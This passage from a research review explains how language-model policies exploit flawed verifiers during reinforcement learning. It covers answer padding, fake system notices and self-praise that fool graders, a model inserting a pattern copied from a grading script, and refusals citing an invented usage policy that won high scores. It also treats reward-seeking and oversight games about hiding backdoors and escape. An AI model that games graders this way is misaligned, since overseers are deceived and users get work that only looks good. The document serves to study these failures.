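If the means are 1 point apart, this happens at about 260 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and at about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. So a small difference in the spread of a verifier's scores for wrong answers can determine whether anyone sees a decline. The earlier Gaussian model never shows a decline because it gives good and bad answers the same spread of errors.

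If correct answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, accuracy keeps rising. If they have the lower mean but the wider spread, accuracy falls at first and recovers later. If they have both the lower mean and the narrower spread, accuracy keeps falling.

To see which case is common, Yano and colleagues had six open reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a model that had attempted it. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger spread, which makes accuracy rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. They also built a rule that estimates N* from the scores alone and stops sampling there. For a reward model whose picks often got worse with more answers, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation on the affected datasets. But it assumes that the cluster of higher scores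 contains the correct answers, which is hard to check in an unverifiable domain, and essays may not fall into two groups at all.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact answer

A verifier's scores on fixed answers can suggest when it will fail, but they don't show what a policy learns from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in a setting where a program can calculate the true reward of every answer.

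The setting is access control. A *gate* is an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Ten features describe each request, including the user's role and the target domain, and there are 124,416 possible requests. The model has to explain a gate's decision by citing the features that caused it. A program can check every possible request to find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine the decision.

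The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of cited features that matter, and recall, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers, with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. If three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five others, recall is 1, precision is 3/8, and the harmonic mean is 0.55. An explanation that cites only the three scores 1.

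Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this exact verifier in seven ways:

- The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision, so extra ones cost nothing.
- The recall-only verifier measures recall without precision.
- The noisy verifier randomly misreads which features an explanation cites.
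- The coarse verifier can't tell certain related features apart.
- The outdated verifier uses a gate with one rule missing.
- The language-model verifier uses Claude Haiku to read which features an explanation cites.

Before any training, they tested the verifiers on prepared explanations, some accurate, some padded with irrelevant features and some plainly wrong. They measured each verifier's *selection error*, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also measured the average difference between its score and the true reward. A verifier is *optimistic* if it scores too high on average and *pessimistic* if it scores too low.

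They then trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 updates against each verifier, while the exact verifier scored every answer in the background. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on gates it never saw in training.

| Training verifier | Selection error before training | True reward after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the missing rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
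| Language model | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noisy, 5% of features misread | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 15% misread | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Noisy, 30% misread | 0.308 | 0.641 |

The model clearly exploited the sufficiency verifier. In one run the verifier's score reached 0.940 while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its answers with extra features, and in the second run the average number cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The same happened with the recall-only verifier, which is optimistic for a different reason. Its score reached 0.974 while true reward fell to 0.692.

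The outcome-only verifier failed because the model nearly always stated the right decision. The answers in a group therefore usually got equal scores, and 137 of the 150 updates had no training signal.

Noise also lowered true reward, but the noisy verifier's own score fell further. A developer watching that score would see that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency verifier's score made training look successful. By the end of training, the outdated verifier scored answers more than 0.3 too low, but it did no harm because it mostly ranked them in the right order.

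Training against the language model went about as well as training against the exact verifier. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the language model only had to identify which features an explanation cited. Exact calculations handled the rest of the verification. The result is weak evidence about training against a language model that has to judge for itself whether a treatment plan is sound.

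Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied each verifier's selection error by the share of updates that had any signal, and compared this product with the damage, measured as the shortfall from training with the exact verifier. The damage was about 1.81 times the product for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 times for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half the updates, the damage would be 0.18 and 0.08 respectively. Optimistic errors thus did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same product (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3), probably because they reward bad habits that the model can adopt, while pessimistic errors mostly withhold credit from good answers. They fitted these numbers after the runs had finished, using only 13 of them.

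They then repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was clear in seven, but it ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trained parameters and the amount of training didn't explain the gap. Optimistic errors again did more damage per unit, about 3.2 times as much, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

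One of the new runs suggests that the damage also depends on the model's skill. A model that started with a true reward of 0.672 showed almost no damage. After more initial training, the same model started at 0.764, and the damage rose to 0.09. Exploiting this verifier apparently took some competence, so a verifier that seems safe with a weak policy may not stay safe as the policy improves.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the limit

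A verifier that is highly accurate on ordinary answers can still be unsafe to train against, but its accuracy gives some indication of how well it will withstand optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstood optimisation equally well, whether the error was due to model size or training data. But those models were all of one kind and were trained on labels from the same source.

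Accuracy was a worse guide in the story-writing experiments. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one reasoning verifier at several points in its training and used each to train a policy. The policy trained with a copy that had 79.2% accuracy wrote better stories, by the gold model's ratings, than the one trained with a later copy that had 82.3%. In the access-control experiments, the outcome-only verifier ranked explanations no better than chance, yet it did less damage than the sufficiency verifier, which ranked 79% of pairs correctly.

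Selection error is just one minus accuracy on pairs, but it was more informative than an ordinary accuracy score because the test explanations included padding, which training later rewarded. If the test had contained only honest attempts of similar length, the sufficiency verifier might have looked excellent.

Three properties of a verifier are better guides to its limit. The most important is whether it correctly ranks the answers it scores highest, since best-of-N and reinforcement learning both move towards them. The second is the direction of its errors among those answers, because training pulls the policy towards overrated answers but not underrated ones. The third is whether its scores keep separating better answers from worse ones as the policy improves. If they don't, training stalls before it reaches any limit. How soon a policy meets the errors also depends on the policy and the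 prompts.

All three are harder to measure without an answer key. For medical advice, specialists could grade a sample of the verifier's highest-rated answers and see how many are overrated. They would have to repeat this during training, because the highest-rated answers change as the policy changes.

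## How a policy finds and spreads a verifier's errors

A verifier's error affects training only if the policy produces an answer that triggers it. Suppose a verifier gives top marks to any legal memo that ends with a certain Latin phrase. If the policy writes the phrase once in 10,000 memos and each update uses 256 memos, the phrase turns up about once every 39 updates. The memo that contains it scores above the others in its group, so the update makes the phrase slightly more likely. As this repeats, the phrase appears more and more often, until most memos end with it.

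### Exposure

How fast a flaw spreads at first depends on the policy's *propensity* for it, which is the share of the policy's answers that contain it, and on the verifier's false-positive rate for that flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the product of the two *exposure*. Exposure multiplied by the number of answers per update is the expected number of flawed answers that the verifier rewards in each update.

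Two flaws from one of their runs, with 256 answers per update, show why both numbers matter:

| Flaw | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded answers per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming authority for an answer that isn't there | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Asserting that a proof exists, with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The policy began exploiting the first flaw heavily within 60 updates, and the second disappeared from its answers. A developer who tested only the verifier would have worried about the second flaw instead.

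Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using seven verifiers in 36 main runs. The verifiers were given the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. A separate rule-based checker supplied the gold reward. For each flaw, the researchers tracked the share of test answers that contained the flaw and passed the verifier despite being wrong. They counted the flaw as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

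This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. The first flaw that the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. The 12 runs started from three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. But Lyu and colleagues ran six more from separate starting points, each with a pair of flaws in which one had higher exposure and the other had a higher false-positive rate or propensity. They recorded the predictions based on each measure before training, and the policy exploited the flaw with higher exposure first in all six runs.

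Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure about halved the number of updates before the policy began exploiting a flaw, which is expected if a flaw needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to become established. A verifier's overall accuracy was much less useful for predicting exploitation. One verifier classified 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, averaged over right and wrong ones, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate but accepted the flaws less often, and the policy exploited that model in only one run.

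The prediction covers only the first exploit. Once most answers contain the same flaw, they compete mainly with each other, and a flaw the verifier accepts 90% of the time will displace one it accepts 60% of the time, as long as the policy still produces both. In three of the six additional runs, a second flaw with a higher false-positive rate replaced the first. In two repeated runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the flaw the policy had originally exploited. The policy exploited a different flaw instead, only 10 or 20 updates later than it had exploited the original.

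The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers planted the flaws. Among 174,760 answers from the original policy, only 19 contained any of the 14 kinds of flaw studied. The researchers therefore mixed flawed answers into a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The flawed answers made up about a quarter of the examples in most of the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six additional ones. Three control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation in 300 updates.

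At the natural rate, even a verifier that accepted every flawed answer would reward fewer than 0.03 of them per update. If the relationship between exposure and timing held at rates this low, exploitation would begin after roughly 10,000 updates, but nobody has tested that. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which of several known flaws a policy will exploit first, but it provides little evidence about how long a policy takes to come up with a flaw by itself. A larger policy may also produce flaws that nobody thought to list.

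### Why hard prompts are riskier

How much each undeserved reward matters depends on the other answers in its group. Suppose the verifier gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts a share q of a group of eight. With the convention that divides by seven when calculating the standard deviation, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the verifier accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. On a hard prompt, where the policy rarely finds a right answer, an exploit is often the only answer that passes, so the update pushes strongly towards it. On an easy prompt, several good answers also pass, so the exploit gets a smaller advantage.

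An easy prompt can even discourage a flaw that the verifier usually accepts. Averaged over the times it passes and the times it fails, a flaw's advantage is roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where FPR is its false-positive rate. Take a flaw that passes 61% of the time. If the verifier accepts 21% of all answers to a prompt, the average advantage is 0.98, and the flaw spreads quickly. If it accepts 64%, the average advantage is −0.06, because an ordinary answer is now a slightly better bet.

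Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Among runs with planted flaws, exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 on the hard problems and in none of 12 on the easy ones. The verifiers accepted the flaws equally often in both sets, but an accepted flaw got about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. Without the division by the standard deviation, which some developers omit, the advantage would still have been more than twice as large. The two sets came from somewhat different sources, which may account for part of the difference in exploitation.

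This is awkward for training in unverifiable domains, because a policy may also have the most to learn from hard prompts. Developers who replace prompts the policy has mastered with harder ones would keep recreating these conditions.

### Kinds of exploit

The crudest exploits contain only a single punctuation mark or the opening words of a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that Lyu and colleagues used as a verifier, accepted the punctuation mark as correct on 69% of problems and the opening words on 86%. A 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026 accepted the punctuation mark on 85% of problems but almost none of the other exploits tested. Another 2026 model from the same family, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each exploit on at most 1.5% of problems. It is hard to predict from a verifier's size or age which exploits it will accept.

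In other exploits, the answer contains text that looks like part of the grading process, such as a fake system notice or a ready-made verdict. These can work because a language model receives its instructions and the answer as one piece of text and may treat part of the answer as instructions. One mathematics model accepted a fake system notice on 30% of problems.

Self-praise is a milder version, in which the policy describes its answer as complete or excellent. In Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a small model was trained using its own ratings of its answers as the reward, on a scale from 0 to 9 with no criteria. By the end of one of the 60 runs, the model was writing that its draft was complete and had earned full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and the other runs produced varied behaviors, including claims of having feelings. Liu and colleagues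 provide stronger evidence, because their policies learned to praise their own refusals when trained against a separate reasoning verifier.

Fluent reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion is probably the most worrying kind of error for medicine or law, since it looks like the reasoning in a good answer. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored one investigation at a time. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behaviour. The policies learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established, habits that nobody had planted in them.

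Rosu and Wang had more success with a verifier that compared two investigations of the same model. A policy can't learn when to report no problems if it is rewarded only for finding them, so they also had to include models with nothing to find. Without those models, the policy raised too many false alarms.

Padding exploits a verifier that prefers longer or more thorough-looking answers, as in the access-control experiments, where the policy cited features that didn't matter. A checklist can also lead to padding, with the policy writing a sentence for every item. Length also carries over easily to new prompts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that verifiers that favoured long answers produced policies that wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs they checked. Longer answers aren't always worse. In one case, the policy began to answer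 in full sentences and correctly answered about a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

### Inherited blind spots

Yue and Vance mainly studied what else a policy learns from its verifier. In 814 runs with many different verifiers, they trained two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the verifier was more likely than not to accept the answer.

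A verifier's errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. In one test, the verifier accepted 35% of wrong answers by an arbitrary rule, with no pattern for the policy to learn. After training, the rule accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is what chance would give. The policy had memorised individual wrong answers without learning anything general from them.

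Unfortunately, correct knowledge also carried over very little to new questions. Training with an answer key, or with a much stronger verifier, added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. The reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, and the policy has to answer new questions without the verifier.

A verifier's errors spread widely when they affect a whole kind of question. Before training, the Llama model correctly named the capitals of 187 former states on the researchers' test list, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included twelve about other former states that it also answered correctly. A strict verifier, which accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right, rejected eleven of the twelve. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 but still named the capitals of nearly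 all present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused, so training hadn't erased most of these answers.

To test whether these twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand and changed nothing else. With a verifier that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, the policy refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve verdicts were "accept" and 90% when all were "reject".

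Llama also declined to give between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own verifier would have accepted, depending on the verifier. A majority vote of five verifiers didn't prevent the loss, because they rejected similar answers. A developer wouldn't have noticed the loss from Llama's overall accuracy or how often it declined to answer, since both looked normal for a policy trained against a verifier that strict.

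These verifiers were too harsh, and in the access-control experiments harsh errors did less damage than generous ones. The capitals case suggests that harsh errors can still do a lot of damage if they all fall on one recognisable kind of question. By analogy, a verifier that tends to reject confident diagnoses of rare diseases might teach a policy never to make one. Nobody has shown this for long answers. Yue and Vance tried once to find blind spots on a different task, which involved refusing requests, but the result was inconclusive because the verifiers' rejections didn't cluster by category.

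### From separate exploits to pleasing the grader

A habit can spread even if no verifier rewards it, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

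Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability, and ΔT is the change in the average amount of the trait. If 20% of answers open with a compliment, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average, the covariance is 0.04 and the share rises to 24%. This can happen even if the compliments didn't help, as long as they occurred in answers that did well for other reasons.

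Soubki and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. They rewarded a small model only for being right, and the reward contained no errors. Even so, if the suggestion was correct at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

The trait that spreads could also be a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from exploitation. A model that considers faking a test result, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without exploiting anything. An agent in a boat-racing game that spins in circles to collect points exploits the reward without having any concept of a grader.

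Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that acts to satisfy the grader then behaves the same as one that acts to do the task well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning rather than in the prompt because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may recognise the test and choose whatever looks good.

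They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader barely affected the early version but strongly affected the late one. Fourteen coding tests, most of them unrelated to promises, showed a similar pattern. In those tests, the documents described trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

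Exploitation and reward-seeking also seem to reinforce each other. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

It is less clear how common this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked exactly, and found no such effect. This was a small project done during a training course, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models reward-seeking. The o3 results also compare stages of a single run, so they can't separate the effect of flawed graders from the effect of more training.

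There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to become more common as training becomes more varied. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced by only ten updates, while guessing what the grader wants can be reinforced by all 1,000. If all the updates were on one kind of task, they could all reinforce the trick too, and it might be simpler to learn than guessing what the grader wants.

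*Physics of RL*, a post that explores this with a toy model, finds that more variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires variety to increase by about the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like the one from variety, which are still mostly qualitative.

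Reward-seeking, or guessing what the grader rewards, works on many kinds of task, but so do careful reasoning and trying to do the task well. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour all three. Reward-seeking has an advantage over the other two only where the grader rewards something other than good work and the policy can tell what that is. An error shared by many verifiers, such as a preference for confident answers, would provide that advantage on almost every task. Varied training with accurate verifiers would provide much less of it, but wouldn't remove reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly guesses what an accurate verifier rewards gets full marks.

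Reward-seeking would also change how policies discover errors. In the Latin example, the policy had to find the phrase by chance. A late version of o3 found a grading script in its working files, saw that the script checked for a pattern, and added that pattern to its code, where it served no purpose. Any sample taken before it read the script would have shown a propensity close to zero for that flaw, so a prediction based on exposure would have missed it.

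## Larger verifiers and verifiers that reason longer

The simplest way to strengthen a verifier is to use a larger model. Developers can also let it write out its reasoning before grading, or have it grade each answer several times and average the grades. These methods need only more computation, whereas search engines and code execution bring in information from outside the model.

How much larger or longer-reasoning verifiers help depends on what limits scaling, and there are two accounts of that limit. On the *gap account*, exploitation depends on the difference in skill between verifier and policy. A policy that is better at the task than its verifier can make mistakes the verifier can't detect, so the verifier has to improve whenever the policy does. On the *error account*, exploitation depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. A weak policy can then exploit a very capable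 verifier that has an easily triggered flaw, and a developer gains more by removing flaws than by staying ahead of the policy in general skill.

Some evidence fits both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy exploited a frozen verifier weaker than itself, and did so faster when the researchers weakened the verifier further. Weakening the verifier widened the gap between it and the policy, but a weaker verifier also makes more errors.

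### Oversight as a contest between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the gap account into mathematical form. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, a model that tries to get something past the Guard. Each model has an Elo rating for each role, as in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

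where $E_H$ and $E_G$ are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins 24% of games, and if it is 400 points ahead, 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues assume that this skill is flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when further ability brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses. The slope of the rise determines how much an advantage in general ability affects the win rate. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability have equal ratings in some game, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. The Guard wins 9% of games if the Houdini's slope is 1, and 36% if it is 0.25.

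Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games, using public ratings from the website Chatbot Arena to measure general ability. In debates, a more capable judge did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading it. When the Houdini had to hide a backdoor in a program, its win rate rose steeply with general ability and the Guard's rose much less. But the Houdini improved mostly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, and the working backdoors were no better hidden.

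They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more capable through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a role-played escape attempt. With the same gap in general ability, oversight was about five times as likely to succeed in debate as in the backdoor or escape games. The models in these games were fixed, but in reinforcement learning, even a policy that gets past its verifier only 9% of the time can learn from those successes and soon do it far more often.

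### Twelve pairings of policy and verifier

An experiment can separate the two accounts by including policy-verifier pairings with similar gaps but different verifiers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy initially solved 33% of held-out problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 61%. Wang tested 12 of the 16 possible pairings between these policies and eight frozen verifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

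Each verifier saw a problem and a solution and judged whether the final answer was correct without writing any reasoning. The reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". The verifiers never saw the answer key, just as a verifier in an unverifiable domain would have none, but Wang could use the key to count the wrong answers they accepted.

Over 150 to 250 updates, the verifiers came to accept a larger share of held-out answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. The policies' average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any pairing, and in several it collapsed. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the verifier accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%.

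The wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them to get 31 instead of 41. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

As a control, Wang trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the verifiers caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. It may have been unable to learn much from such a short run with any reward.

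Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings Wang checked, the policy had mostly learned to make fewer of the mistakes caused by choosing words randomly during training. For example, after 50 updates against a three-billion-parameter verifier, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points when it chose words randomly, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the likeliest word.

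### What the pairings show about the gap

Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in a verifier's false-positive rate during training, divided by the largest rise possible. One verifier accepted 26.5% of wrong answers before training and about 86% near the end, a depth of roughly 0.81. Wang measured a verifier's quality by its *discrimination*, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Discrimination is 0.5 for a verifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

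The capability gap combines the verifier's discrimination D with the policy's initial accuracy a:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{D}{1-D} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a discrimination of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33, this is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. Before running most of the experiment, Wang chose two pairs of pairings to compare:

| Comparison | Policy | Verifier | Gap | Discrimination | Updates to reach a depth of 0.5 | Final depth |
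|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the verifier with the larger lead over its policy failed sooner and more completely than the verifier with better discrimination. If the gap account were right, the verifier with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long.

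Over all 12 pairings, the correlation between final depth and discrimination was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better verifiers were exploited less. The correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. Still, the experiment can't formally separate the two accounts, because the gap is calculated from discrimination and, with only two policies, the two measures mostly move together. The difference between the correlations could be zero, and neither measure clearly predicted how soon exploitation began.

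The accounts also overlap, because a verifier's errors depend partly on the policy it grades. All four verifiers that graded both policies had lower discrimination on the larger policy's answers, probably because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

Within the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo families, larger verifiers resisted exploitation better than smaller ones. Size was not a useful guide across families. Among verifiers with seven or eight billion parameters, the final depth with the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

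These models are tiny by current standards, and each pairing had two to four runs. The experiment also barely tests the most important case for the gap account, a verifier clearly weaker than its policy. Only one verifier was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5%, compared with 61%). Wang saw no sign of a gap effect there, but that verifier came from a different family, and both it and the verifier it was compared with ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer.

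### Verifier and policy size in larger experiments

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in medicine. All three were trained against the same weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. This share started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies. The largest policy didn't exploit the verifier more than the smallest did, which is hard to explain if the gap between policy and verifier determines how far the policy exploits it.

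Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier kept the share between 15% and 21% throughout the run with the smallest policy. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked 10.3% of all medical criteria as met, compared with 4.8% for gpt-oss-120b, so halving these errors delayed the peak past the end of the run. Over the course of training, gpt-oss-120b still made the same kinds of error, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but about one-seventh as often.

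In this study too, a model's size was a poor predictor of its errors. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly marked 37.1% of the medical criteria as met, compared with 5.0% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that verifiers with 32 and 235 billion parameters and a proprietary Claude Sonnet model trained policies of comparable quality. The Sonnet verifier favoured longer answers, and more answers from the policy trained with it reached the length limit.

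Larger verifiers helped in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, which trained a four-billion-parameter policy against verifiers that chose between two stories without reasoning. The gold model rated the best policy trained against the 14-billion-parameter verifier at 1,719, compared with 1,488 for the best one trained against the four-billion-parameter verifier. That difference means winning about 79% of comparisons. *RewardDance* (2025) describes a similar advantage in image generation for reward models of up to 26 billion parameters, although its evidence of resistance to exploitation is indirect, inferred from how widely the rewards vary.

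One result from the story-writing experiments supports the gap account. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same reasoning verifier, the larger policies peaked earlier. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 updates. The four-billion-parameter policy peaked at around update 320, and the eight-billion-parameter policy at around update 130. They didn't see this pattern with a verifier that didn't reason. So the verifier's errors are the better-supported explanation of how deep exploitation goes, but a more capable policy may sometimes find those errors sooner.

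### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of verifiers with and without reasoning. They used gpt-oss-120b to provide the gold reward, and trained the smaller verifiers on its scores, from 0 to 9, for about 164,000 answers. Any difference between the scores a policy gets from a verifier and from gpt-oss-120b should therefore come from the verifier's errors rather than different standards.

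The verifiers were Qwen3 models. Those without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output only the score. The reasoning verifiers had up to 8 billion, because they take more compute to train and run. They first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for accurate scores. The reward was 1 minus 1/81 of the squared error, so a score off by two points earned 0.95. Liu and colleagues used these verifiers to train three policies with four to eight billion parameters on everyday requests, for up to 1,200 updates.

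Policies had exploited every non-reasoning verifier by the end of training. Larger verifiers delayed the decline in gold reward and raised its peak, but neither the largest verifier nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

With reasoning verifiers of four and eight billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 updates and then sharply. The sharp rise came from the refusals already described, which cited a made-up usage policy and contained praise for their own quality. The Llama policy also wrote a marker after each refusal, as if its answer had ended there. It used the same strategy across 100 answers that Liu and colleagues read.

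The verifier's instructions already contained rules against similar tricks that the researchers had seen in earlier runs. They added rules against this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. In one written judgement, it treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

The strategy also worked on a model that had no part in the training. The Arena-Hard benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. It scored 39.1% on a set of hard technical prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models didn't reach the same level.

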